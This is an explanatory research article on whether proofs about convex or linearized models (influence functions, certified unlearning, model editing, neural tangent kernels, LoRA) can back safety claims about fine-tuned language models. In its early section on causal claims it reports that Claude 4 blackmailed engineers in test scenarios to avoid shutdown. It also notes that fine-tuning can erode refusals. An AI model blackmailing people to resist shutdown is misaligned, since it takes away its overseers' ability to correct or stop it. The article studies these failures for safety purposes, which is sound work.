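# When guarantees proven for convex or linearized models can justify safety claims about fine-tuned deep networks

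## What do these guarantees promise, and why do they assume a convex or linear model?

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on new data or with rewards, usually to give it a skill or a style of answering. Most models also learn to refuse dangerous requests during fine-tuning, and later fine-tuning can weaken this behavior.

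Researchers have methods for tracing what a model learned back to its training data, for removing it, for rewriting it, and for shielding it from further training. Many of these methods come with a guarantee: a proven statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, the method's error is at most this much". Most of the proofs assume that the training loss is convex, or that the model is linear in its parameters. A deep network has neither property, though some fine-tuning stays close to a linear approximation. This matters because people would like to rest safety claims on the proofs. A safety claim is a statement about a particular model that someone relies on to avoid harm, and a developer might make any of these four about a fine-tuned model:

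1. This data caused that behaviour.
2. This data no longer affects the model.
3. This edit changed nothing else.
4. This fine-tuning left the refusals alone.

### What each claim asserts

In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in the model's safety training, which consisted overwhelmingly of chat without tool use. They argue that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely ones learned from science fiction. In their experiments, training on documents about Claude's intended values, with many stories of well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that such stories can change the behaviour, but weaker evidence that science fiction in the pretraining data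 caused it, since a direct test would mean repeating pretraining without that fiction.

That direct test is counterfactual retraining, which means training again without certain data to see what the model would have been. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. They use an influence function, a formula based on gradients and curvature at the existing model.

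Claims that data no longer affects a model often have a legal motive. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) cites the right to be forgotten, under which a person can ask for the removal of their data. The benchmark is again the model that training without the data would have produced. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) uses this benchmark to define successful removal. Training and removal both involve some randomness, so each can produce a range of models. For any set of models, the probability that removal produces a model in the set and the probability that retraining does may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 10% when ε = 0.1. Certified unlearning is data removal with a proof that it meets a bound of this kind.

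Model editing means changing chosen weights directly so that a model gives a new answer to particular questions. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) proves that its edits leave a model's output unchanged on what it calls preserved knowledge. The proof concerns a single weight matrix W. The matrix K₀ holds the inputs that W's layer receives for a sample of facts worth keeping. The method only permits changes Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0, so (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀. This equation guarantees only that the layer's output stays the same for the inputs in K₀, which is narrower than the developer's claim that "nothing else" changes.

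For refusals, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines benign fine-tuning as training on data with no harmful content and no demonstrations of refusal. It measures safety by the share of harmful requests that draw an answer a judge model rates unsafe. That share is close to zero by design in the original model, and the claim is that it stays there after fine-tuning. One common argument for this claim, which *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) disputes, is that if refusals depend on only a few directions among billions, an unrelated change to the parameters should barely move them along those directions. For a random change, about d/n of its squared length falls in d chosen directions out of n. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 7 billion parameters, that is one part in seven million. The paper objects that real fine-tuning does not move in random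 directions.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

A network's parameters, written together as θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training data with those parameters. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training takes a small step against the gradient, recomputes the gradient at the new parameters, and repeats. Fine-tuning follows the same procedure as pretraining but starts from the pretrained parameters instead of random ones.

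The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes curvature, which is how the slopes of the loss change as the parameters change. For a model with one parameter, the gradient and Hessian are the ordinary first and second derivatives.

A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. The picture is a cup. A convex loss has no local minimum that is not global, so a point with zero gradient is a best possible point. It need not be the only one, because the bottom of the cup may be flat. A strongly convex loss rules that out. It curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount μ > 0, which in symbols is

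L(θ′) ≥ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (μ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

for every pair θ and θ′. As the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, the graph of such a function cannot contain a flat segment. It has exactly one minimum, whereas a merely convex function may have several, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out.

Uniqueness matters because "the model that training without this data would have produced" is well defined only if training always leads to the same model. With a strongly convex loss and enough training, the starting point and the order of the examples don't affect the result.

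Strong convexity also gives a way of telling how far away the minimum is without finding it. Let d be the distance from θ to the minimum. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so applying the inequality from there shows that the loss at θ exceeds the lowest loss by at least μd²/2. Applying it from θ instead, and completing the square, shows that the excess is at most ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2μ). *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) puts the two bounds side by side, and together they give

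d ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖ / μ.

A small gradient therefore proves that the minimum is near, but how near depends on μ. If the gradient has length 0.001 and μ is 1, the minimum lies within 0.001. If μ is 0.0001, the minimum could be as far as 10 away. In practice, μ often comes from a penalty that the developer adds to the loss to discourage large parameters.

The one-parameter loss L(t) = (t² − 1)² has two minima, at t = 1 and t = −1, where the loss is zero, and a hump of height 1 between them. The gradient is zero at both minima, even though they lie 2 apart, so measuring a zero gradient at t = 1 doesn't show whether another training run would have ended there or at −1. Formulas that use curvature can go wrong too. A Newton step divides the gradient by the curvature and normally jumps towards a minimum. At t = 0.1, however, the loss curves downward, and the step lands at about −0.002, almost at the top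 of the hump.

### Removing one number by hand

The average of a list of numbers is about the simplest trained model, and it shows every step of a removal. In this example, the training data are ten numbers with mean 5, one of which is 14. The model is a single parameter w, and the loss is the average of ½(w − z)² over the ten numbers z. The gradient of the loss is w − 5 and its second derivative is 1 everywhere, so training ends at w = 5.

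If we delete the 14, the remaining nine numbers add up to 50 − 14 = 36, and their mean is 4. This is the result of counterfactual retraining, which takes almost no computation in this example.

Koh and Liang would use the old model to estimate the minimum after the 14 is deleted. Each number has a weight of 1/10 in the average, so deleting the 14 lowers its weight by 1/10. The minimum's rate of change per unit of weight added to the 14 is minus the gradient of its loss, divided by the curvature: −(5 − 14)/1 = 9. Multiplying this rate by −1/10 gives a shift of −0.9, from 5 to an estimated 4.1.

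Guo and colleagues instead take a Newton step on the retained data. At w = 5, the average loss over the nine remaining numbers has gradient 5 − 4 = 1 and second derivative 1, so the step goes to 5 − 1 = 4, the exact minimum. A Newton step finds the minimum of the parabola that fits the loss at the current point, and here the loss is a parabola. With logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the curvature varies from place to place, so the step misses slightly. The gradient that remains on the retained data bounds this error. Guo and colleagues hide the error by adding random noise to the loss during training.

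We can check the bound from the previous section at 4.1. The gradient at that point, computed on the nine retained numbers, is 4.1 − 4 = 0.1, and μ is 1, so the retrained answer must lie within 0.1 of 4.1. It is 4, which is exactly 0.1 away.

Even with a loss this well behaved, the first-order estimate is off because it divides the 9 by ten, while the true answer divides it by nine. The difference is negligible for one deletion among thousands, but if we delete half of the data, the same formula moves the mean only half as far as it should. Convexity guarantees a unique answer, but it doesn't guarantee that a given approximation to that answer is good.

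### Making a network linear

A deep network has nothing like the loss of the ten-number example, but one can replace the network by a simpler model that does. Let f(x; θ) be its output for input x, and θ₀ its pretrained parameters. The linearized model is the first-order Taylor approximation around θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient is that of the output, and it stays fixed at its value for the pretrained network. The approximation is a linear function of θ plus a constant, but it can still be a complicated function of the input.

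Training this model on an ordinary loss is a convex problem. When θ moves along a straight line, the model's outputs do too. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting words, are both convex functions of the outputs, so the loss never curves downward along that line. The same holds for every line, whether θ has ten entries or ten billion.

When a model has more parameters than the training examples can determine, some parameter changes leave every training output the same, so the loss is flat in those directions and has no unique minimizer. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) addresses this by adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which makes the loss strongly convex with μ at least λ. Every non-empty set of retained data then has exactly one minimizer. The paper limits its method to networks that stay close to their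 linearization throughout training. In this lazy regime, the inner products of the output gradients, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), govern how the outputs change.

The two-minimum loss shows what linearization gets wrong. Suppose a model has one parameter t and outputs t², and training pushes the output towards 1 with squared error, so the loss is (t² − 1)². Linearized at t₀ = 1.1, the output becomes 2.2t − 1.21, which reaches 1 at about t = 1.005. The real output there is about 1.009, so the linearization error is under 0.01. Linearized at t₀ = 2, the output reaches 1 at t = 1.25, where the real output is about 1.56. The error in this example is the square of the distance t has moved from t₀. The linearized loss also has only one minimum, whichever side of zero t₀ is on, while the real loss has two, at t = −1 and t = 1. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon,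 Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that linearizing real networks sidesteps the non-convexity of training but misses how they form new internal features as they learn.

### Two assumptions that people run together

Convexity and linearity are separate assumptions, but they are easy to confuse because training a linearized model with an ordinary loss is a convex problem. Examples with one parameter t cover all four combinations of convex or not and linear or not.

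| Output | Loss | Model linear in t? | Loss convex in t? |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | squared error, target 1 | yes | yes |
| t | squared error with a cap on large errors, target 1 | yes | no |
| t² | squared error, target −1 | no | yes |
| t² | squared error, target 1 | no | no |

In the third row, the loss (t² + 1)² is strongly convex even though the model is not linear, because its second derivative is never below 4. Simon and colleagues distinguish models that are linear in the data from models that are linear in the parameters. A network that multiplies its input by a and then by b is linear in the data but not in the parameters. If we train it to map 1 to 1, the loss is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 at the midpoint a = b = 0, so the loss is not convex.

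The four safety claims depend on these assumptions in different ways. Claims about causes and removal compare the model with a retrained one, and their proofs use convexity to make that retrained model unique. The preservation proof for AlphaEdit uses the fact that a layer's output is linear in its own weight matrix. A weight change that maps the chosen inputs to zero therefore leaves the layer's output on them exactly unchanged, whatever the shape of the loss. The argument about refusals needs something closer to a fixed local geometry, in which the sensitive directions stay the same throughout training. Springer and colleagues object mainly to this assumption, because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend training towards directions that its first steps avoided.

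### What follows when an assumption fails

A guarantee limits the error to a stated amount only if its assumptions hold. If they fail, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the case, so the error may be enormous or tiny. In the two-minimum example, a zero gradient at t = 1 does not prove that retraining would end there, although it will if it starts at t = 0.9 and takes small steps.

Koh and Liang acknowledge that their theory breaks down for non-convex models, but they report experiments in which the estimates remained informative. The support for using the formula on such models comes from those experiments. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, observe that evaluations of that method do not always state what its guarantee depends on. The guarantee requires the method to have correctly located where the model represents a fact, and it covers a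 fixed sample of knowledge taken once before editing begins.

A proof can also be correct and still fall short of the claim it is meant to support. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight would be exactly zero if a certain record had never been in the training data. Suppose a removal method provably brings that weight to within 0.001 of zero. The parameters are very close to the retrained ones, as the theorem guarantees, but anyone who sees a weight of 0.001 instead of zero can tell that the record was there.

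## Under what conditions does a fine-tuned network stay close to its linear approximation?

A linearized model stays close to the real network as long as fine-tuning leaves the network's output gradients nearly unchanged. Researchers have proved that this happens when the network is very wide, when its output scale is large, when the pretrained model can almost do the task already, or when training penalizes distance from the pretrained weights.

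### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a network takes one gradient step of size η on a training example x′. Let χ be the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output on x′. For the loss ½(f − y)², χ is just the error f − y. The step changes the parameters by −ηχ∇f(x′; θ), so to first order the output on any other input x changes by

−ηχ ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ).

The inner product of the two gradients is the NTK, written K(x, x′). It measures how strongly training on x′ changes the output on x. If K(x, x′) is 2 and the output on x′ is 0.1 too low, a training step on x′ with η = 0.01 raises the output on x by about 0.002.

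In a real network the gradients depend on θ, so the kernel changes during training. In the linearized model it stays constant, and the parameters then drop out of the calculation: the current errors and a fixed table of numbers determine how every output changes next. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, solved this case for squared error and very small steps. The errors on the training examples split into independent components, one for each eigenvector of the table, and each component shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. If no eigenvalue is zero, long training ends at

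f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the pretrained network, X the training inputs and Y their targets. This is kernel regression, a standard method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. With a single training example x₁, K(x₁, x₁) = 2 and K(x, x₁) = 1, training that raises the output on x₁ by 0.1 raises the output on x by half as much.

A constant kernel makes proofs about training data much easier. We can compute the result of training without one example by deleting that example's row and column from K(X, X) and solving the equation again. The penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² adds λ to each diagonal entry of K(X, X), which makes the matrix invertible even if some of its eigenvalues were zero.

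### Width and output scale

Jacot and colleagues first proved that the kernel can stay constant, for fully connected networks that start from random Gaussian weights and divide each layer's input by the square root of the previous layer's width. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the initial kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the random weights. With squared error, the kernel then remains equal to that function over any fixed period of training. In a very wide layer, many small changes in activation add up to a substantial change in the output, so each unit's activation needs to change only slightly.

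Width alone does not keep a network close to its linear approximation. Simon and colleagues describe a different infinite-width limit in which the final-layer weights shrink in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width. The other weights then have to move further to produce the same change in the output, so the network's features change too.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that the real cause of lazy training is the scale of the output. For squared error, their criterion is that

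κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²

must be much smaller than 1. Here f(θ₀) − y is the initial error on the training data, Df is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, and D²f contains their second derivatives. A rough argument shows where the formula comes from. To remove an error of size e, the parameters must move a distance of about e/‖Df‖. Over that distance, the first derivatives change by about ‖D²f‖ times e/‖Df‖. Dividing by ‖Df‖ gives their relative change, which is κ.

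Multiplying the output by a large number α multiplies its first and second derivatives by α, so the ratio ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖² falls as 1/α. If the output is zero at the start, the initial error doesn't change, so κ falls too. Chizat and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the real and linearized outputs differ by an amount of order 1/α over any fixed training time. This result helps little with fine-tuning because a pretrained network's outputs are not zero, so multiplying them by α would also increase the initial error.

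A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, so a large κ doesn't prove that the features change. In the same paper's experiments, convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse in the lazy regime than in ordinary training.

### A model with two parameters

The network f(x) = uvx, which multiplies its input by two parameters in turn, is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose training uses only the input x = 1 and starts from u = v = 1, where the output is 1 and its derivatives with respect to u and v are both 1. The linearized output is u + v − 1, so the linearization error is uv − (u + v − 1) = (u − 1)(v − 1). The kernel K(1, 1) is u² + v². By symmetry, u and v remain equal throughout training.

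| | Target 1.1 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|
| u and v after training | 1.049 | 2 |
| Linearized output at those parameters | 1.0976 | 3 |
| Linearization error | 0.0024 | 1 |
| Error as a share of the change in output | 2.4% | 33% |
| Kernel before and after training | 2 and 2.2 | 2 and 8 |
| κ at the start | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| u and v after training the linearized model | 1.05 | 2.5 |

In the formula for κ, ‖Df‖² is 1² + 1² = 2 and ‖D²f‖ is 1, so κ is half the initial error. κ correctly separates the two cases before training. For the target of 4, the kernel quadruples, so by the end of training the real model corrects a given error four times as fast as the linearized one.

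Chizat and colleagues also prove a bound with explicit constants for squared error, but it is conservative for this model. With very small steps and a target of 1.1, the real and linearized outputs differ by at most about 0.0016 during training. The bound at the moment of the largest difference is about 0.015. It then keeps growing with the square of the training time, while the actual difference shrinks to zero as both models reach the target.

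### Tasks that a pretrained model can almost do

The infinite-width theorems don't cover a fine-tuned language model. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones, and the model's features already changed a great deal during pretraining. Developers also usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, whereas the original kernel describes plain gradient descent.

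Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, developed a theory for this setting. They say that training shows kernel behaviour if it has two properties:

- **Linearization:** each step changes the output by about as much as the current gradient predicts, so f(x; θₜ) − f(x; θₜ₋₁) ≈ ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁)·(θₜ − θₜ₋₁).
- **Fixed features:** the gradient stays about the same as before fine-tuning, so ∇f(x; θₜ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀).

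Any smooth network has the linearization property if the steps are small enough. The fixed-features condition is more demanding, because it lets us add up all the steps using only the gradient at the pretrained weights, which gives the linearized model.

The theorem of Malladi and colleagues concerns fine-tuning with a prompt that turns the task into filling in a blank. For example, a prompt for classifying film reviews adds "It was" and a blank after each review, and the model chooses between "great" and "terrible". They call a task natural if χ, the slope of the loss with respect to the output, tends to zero on every example as the pretrained model becomes wider, so that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already do the task perfectly. They prove that fine-tuning on a natural task has both properties in the limit of infinite width, provided that the outputs stay bounded and can still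 change. This condition resembles the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, since a model that starts with a small error doesn't need to move far.

The condition excludes the common practice of fine-tuning a model with a new, randomly initialized classifier on top, because such a classifier makes large errors at first, however wide the network below it is. The condition also seems to exclude some of the fine-tuning that matters most for safety. If someone trains a model to answer requests that it currently refuses, the initial errors are large, and the theorem gives no reason to expect linear behaviour.

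The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't bound the error for a model of any particular width. Malladi and colleagues suggest a quick way to check the natural-task condition, which is to measure before any fine-tuning whether χ is smaller in a wider model. They compared two versions of the language model RoBERTa, with widths 768 and 1,024, on nine tasks. The average χ fell on four tasks, stayed the same on two and rose on three. On the four sentence-pair tasks, it was between 0.47 and 0.56 in both models, close to the 0.5 scored by a model that gives two answers equal probability. This is weak support for the condition, though the difference in width is small and the wider model also has twice as many layers.

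Adam requires a different kernel. Early in training, with a small learning rate, it behaves roughly like a method that moves every parameter by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues show that if training by this method has both properties, the kernel that describes it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·sign(∇f(x′; θ₀)).

The sign-based kernel can give very different answers from the ordinary NTK. Suppose the gradient is (3, 0.1) on input a and (−0.1, 2) on input b. Their inner product is −0.1, so plain gradient descent on one example would hardly affect the other. The sign-based kernel is (3, 0.1)·(−1, 1) = −2.9 for the effect of b on a, and (−0.1, 2)·(1, 1) = 1.9 for the effect of a on b. An analysis based on the wrong kernel could therefore get both the size and the direction of an example's effect wrong. The sign-based kernel covers only early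 training. Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

Instead of hoping that the parameters stay near their starting point, a developer can add a penalty that keeps them there. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, analyse training that minimizes

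‖f(X; θ) − Y‖² + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

Their bounds use three quantities. E is the initial error ‖f(X; θ₀) − Y‖. L limits how fast the outputs on the training inputs change as the parameters move, and M limits how fast the gradients of those outputs change. These two limits need to hold only within some distance r of θ₀.

Theorem 2 bounds how far the parameters move by time t:

‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

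The right-hand side never exceeds 2LE/λ, so doubling the penalty halves the largest distance the parameters can travel. Without the penalty, the bound would be 2LEt, which grows throughout training.

Theorem 3 turns this into a bound on the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of a linearized model after its own training:

gap ≤ 2L²E(4ME/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

Both bounds require the parameters to stay within the distance r, and Theorem 4 gives conditions under which they do. If the penalty strength λ is at least λ₀ = 2LE/r, they stay there permanently. With a weaker penalty, the proof guarantees this only until t = (1/λ) ln(1/(1 − λ/λ₀)).

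When M is zero, the model is exactly linear in its parameters, so its linearization error is zero. The bound in Theorem 3 is still positive because of the "+1". The proof compares a network trained with the penalty to a linearized model trained without it, and the term that remains measures the penalty's effect. Suppose the model is f = θ, with θ₀ = 0, a target of 1 and λ = 2. Training with the penalty ends at 0.5, while the linearized model reaches 1. The gap is 0.5 even though the two models are the same function of θ. In this example, a stronger penalty makes the gap larger.

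Giving both models the same penalty removes this term. The penalty then pulls both sets of outputs back towards the same starting values, which works against any gap between them. If D is the gap, the steps of the original proof lead to

D′ ≤ −λD + 10L²ME²/λ,

where D′ is the rate at which the gap grows. A kernel that changes during training contributes 8 of the 10, and the curvature of the network along its path contributes the other 2. It follows that D is at most 10L²ME²/λ² at all times, provided the parameters remain within the distance r. This bound is zero for a linear model and doesn't grow with time. The penalized linearized model is also the more useful comparison for data removal, because its minimizer is unique.

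The published bound grows with time, roughly in proportion to t when λ is large enough for the bound to hold permanently. As λ approaches zero, the bound becomes 4L²ME²t², which matches the quadratic growth in Chizat and colleagues' result.

Applying either bound to a particular model would require values for L and M, which are hard to obtain. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report an empirical estimate of smoothness that barely changes as they perturb the weights. But they estimate how fast the output changes with the input, whereas the theorems depend on how fast the outputs and their gradients change with the parameters. Sampling can also miss the worst case within the distance r, and the proof requires a limit that holds everywhere within that distance.

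Even with known constants, the theorems would cover only outputs on the training inputs, while a safety claim about refusals usually concerns prompts that were not in the fine-tuning data. The proofs also assume squared error and gradient descent with very small steps, but the paper's experiments use cross-entropy and a variant of Adam. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues give informal reasons why the conclusions should carry over, and their measurements of the gap belong with the other evidence from real fine-tuning. They say explicitly that their analysis doesn't apply to fine-tuning without the penalty.

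### LoRA trains a product

LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and uses W + αBA in its place, where α is a fixed multiplier. It trains only A and B. A has r rows and B has r columns, where the rank r is much smaller than the layer's width n.

This makes "linear" ambiguous. In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) linearize the network in the weight change BA. The output is then linear in BA but not in A and B together, because they are multiplied, like u and v in the two-parameter model. The loss is generally not convex in A and B either, and the best solution is never unique, because doubling B and halving A leaves the product unchanged. However, Ferry and colleagues mention a 2024 proof that LoRA training has no spurious local minima when this kind of linearization holds.

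Developers usually start with a random A and with B = 0. The linearized model then includes BA₀, where A₀ is the initial value of A, but omits B(A − A₀). In the smallest case, each matrix is a single number, starting at A = 1 and B = 0. The omitted term is then about 0.0005 if gradient descent has to raise the product BA by 0.1, but about 1.4, nearly half of the change, if it has to raise BA by 3.

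Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, split the effect of a single training step in the same way. If z is the input to the layer, the step changes LoRA's contribution to the layer's output by

αB(ΔA)z + α(ΔB)Az + α(ΔB)(ΔA)z,

where ΔA and ΔB are the changes in that step. Both matrices change together only in the final term. With the usual start, and a learning rate that keeps the layer's total change at a steady size as the model grows, this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. If B starts random and A starts at zero, with α = 1, it shrinks in proportion to √r/n. For r = 16 and n = 4,096, and ignoring constant factors, that is about a quarter in the first case and a thousandth in the second.

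Small changes in both matrices accumulate, so the starting linearization can become inaccurate even when the joint term in each step is small. Chen and colleagues find that with the usual start and α = 1, Az grows to a size of order √(n/r), which is 16 in the example, compared with about 1 at the start. Most of Az then comes from the change in A, so a linearization around A₀ would miss most of what the layer has learned. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that A behaves almost as if it were fixed at its random starting value. If B starts random and A starts at zero, the linearization misses only a fraction of order r/n, or 0.4% in the example.

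These estimates come from a simplified setting with one LoRA layer, one training example, sign-based updates and a fixed number of steps. The learning rates are also about as large as stable training allows. With a much smaller learning rate, A would move less, and training from the usual initialization could stay nearly linear as well.

Malladi and colleagues prove a more optimistic result. If fine-tuning all the weights by plain gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, then LoRA of sufficiently high rank does too, with nearly the same kernel, because multiplying gradients by a random matrix approximately preserves their inner products. The theorem doesn't help if full fine-tuning lacks kernel behaviour.

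### The endpoint and the path

An endpoint test checks whether fine-tuning was nearly linear by putting the fine-tuned weights into the linearized model and comparing its outputs with the real network's. Malladi and colleagues run a test of this kind. A stronger claim is that training the linearized model from the start would have led to the same result. Chizat and colleagues define lazy training by this claim, and the theorems of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also concern it.

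A model can pass the endpoint test even though the stronger claim is false. Let the output be t + t² − t³, with one parameter t that starts at 0, and let the target be 2. The linearized output is t. Gradient descent with small steps moves t upward but stops at t = 1, where the real output has a local maximum of 1 and its derivative is zero. The linearized output at t = 1 is also 1, so the linearization error is zero. But training the linearized model would have reached the target at t = 2. Measuring the kernel would also reveal the problem, since it is 1 at the start of training and 0 at the end. Malladi and colleagues compare kernels before and after fine-tuning.

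The two-parameter model uvx shows the opposite mismatch. With a target of 4, the endpoint test gives an error of 1, a third of the total change. But the real and linearized models both finish training with the output 4x, so they agree on every input. They reach it with different parameters, since u and v are both 2 in the real model and 2.5 in the linearized one. Using the linearized model's trained weights in the real model would give an output of 6.25 at x = 1 instead of 4.

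Claims about causes and data removal need the stronger kind of agreement, because an endpoint test of the existing model provides no information about the retrained one. The linearized model would have to predict the results of training with and without the data in question, with errors that are small compared with the difference between those results.

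## How large is the linearization error when it is measured in real fine-tuning?

Researchers have measured linearization errors below 1% of the output for small updates on short classification tasks, but the approximation failed completely for two models trained heavily on example answers.

The measurements are hard to compare because studies divide the error by different quantities. Suppose fine-tuning raises an output from 10 to 10.2, and the linearized model gives 10.1. The error is about 1% of the output but half of the change. The error as a share of the change matters more for a claim about what fine-tuning did to a model.

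### Small classification tasks

In 2023, Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks. They used prompts and only 16 or 64 training examples per class, and they repeated each experiment on five random samples of the data. A task had to meet three criteria to count as kernel behaviour:

- Kernel regression with the pretrained model's gradients performs at least 90% as well as fine-tuning.
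- The linearized model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovers at least 50% of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The entries of the kernel change by less than 2.0 on average, relative to their starting values.

Kernel regression consistently met the first criterion on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those tasks showed kernel behaviour. With 16 examples per class, kernel regression scored 88.3% on SST-2, a film-review task, against 89.0% for fine-tuning. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by type, it scored 56.0% against 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the prompt caused this gap, because TREC's prompt was just a colon and barely described the task. Kernel regression also solved AG News, a task about news topics, but fine-tuning with Adam did not solve it in a linear way. They suggest that the learning rate with the best accuracy was probably too large for the approximation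 to hold, although training with a much smaller one could also have solved the task.

Malladi and colleagues chose the cut-offs by hand, for ease of presentation, and urge readers to look at the underlying data. Loose cut-offs suit their purpose of explaining why a very large model can learn from a few dozen examples without overfitting. If a linear model accounts for most of the improvement, the theory of linear models can explain most of the success. But a safety bound must limit what the linear model leaves out, which can be large under these cut-offs. If fine-tuning raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, a linearized model with 75% accuracy meets the cut-off. Even equal accuracy would not show that the two models agree on individual inputs, since they could make different mistakes.

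The cut-off for the kernel is looser still. An entry can go from 1 to −0.9, a change of 1.9, and stay within the limit, even though a training example that used to raise another output would now lower it. A kernel that falls to zero everywhere, as in the one-parameter example t + t² − t³, has changed by only 1.

For comparison, *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) measures the change in the whole kernel matrix relative to its original size. In the lazy regime, this ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/√h, where h is the network's width, so a network four times as wide shows half the change. A network close to the linear limit should therefore score near zero, rather than merely below 2. A generous cut-off is somewhat justified when the average runs over individual entries, because a tiny change in an entry that starts near zero can be large in relative terms.

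### Fine-tuning with a distance penalty

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested whether penalizing distance from the pretrained weights makes fine-tuning more linear in practice. They trained RoBERTa-base with LoRA on SST-2 and on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They then measured the output gap, which is the ordinary distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models, and the KL divergence between those outputs. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in units called nats, and is zero if they are identical.

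| Penalty λ | CoLA: gap | CoLA: KL | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: gap | SST-2: KL | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 0.210 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.160 | 80.2% | 3.40 | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.179 | 80.2% | 3.22 | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 1.39 | 0.200 | 80.4% | 2.64 | 0.476 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.138 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 1.06 | 0.106 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 0.320 | 89.3% |

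A penalty of 10 reduces the KL divergence by about a third on CoLA and a fifth on SST-2, with almost no loss of accuracy. The strongest penalty reduces it further, but accuracy falls by 5 points on CoLA and 2 on SST-2.

These divergences are large for a choice between two answers. The probabilities below assume that the divergences are averages per example, with the fine-tuned model as the reference, and that the fine-tuned model is certain of its answer. A divergence of 0.54 then means that the linearized model gives that answer a probability of e^(−0.54), or 58%. A coin flip would give it 50%, a divergence of 0.69. On SST-2, the probability is only 73% even with the strongest penalty. It is higher on CoLA, at 81% with no penalty and 90% with the strongest.

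The error also doesn't fall steadily as the penalty grows. When Rahimi Afzal and colleagues lowered the penalty on SST-2 from 0.1 to zero, the distance between the trained and pretrained weights rose from 1.59 to 2.52, but the output gap fell from 3.40 to 2.79. On CoLA, the KL divergence is higher with a penalty of 5 than with 0.1. Each row describes a single snapshot of training, so some of this may be noise, but these results do mean that the distance between the weights is a poor stand-in for the error.

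The size of the effect is also puzzling. On SST-2, going from no penalty to the strongest one cuts the weight distance to about a ninth, but it reduces the output gap by only 39%. If the gap came entirely from the network's curvature, it should fall roughly with the square of the distance. The penalty may partly explain the mismatch by creating a gap of its own, as it does in the theorem behind this experiment.

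### Models with more than a billion parameters

In *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the error on Llama and GPT-J models with up to 34 billion parameters. They trained the models on random groups of three datasets, using LoRA or adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen network. The linearization error averaged less than 1% of the output, and was less than 3% when they compressed the frozen weights to 4 bits. On Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the trained weights moved by less than 0.2% of the size of the full set of pretrained weights.

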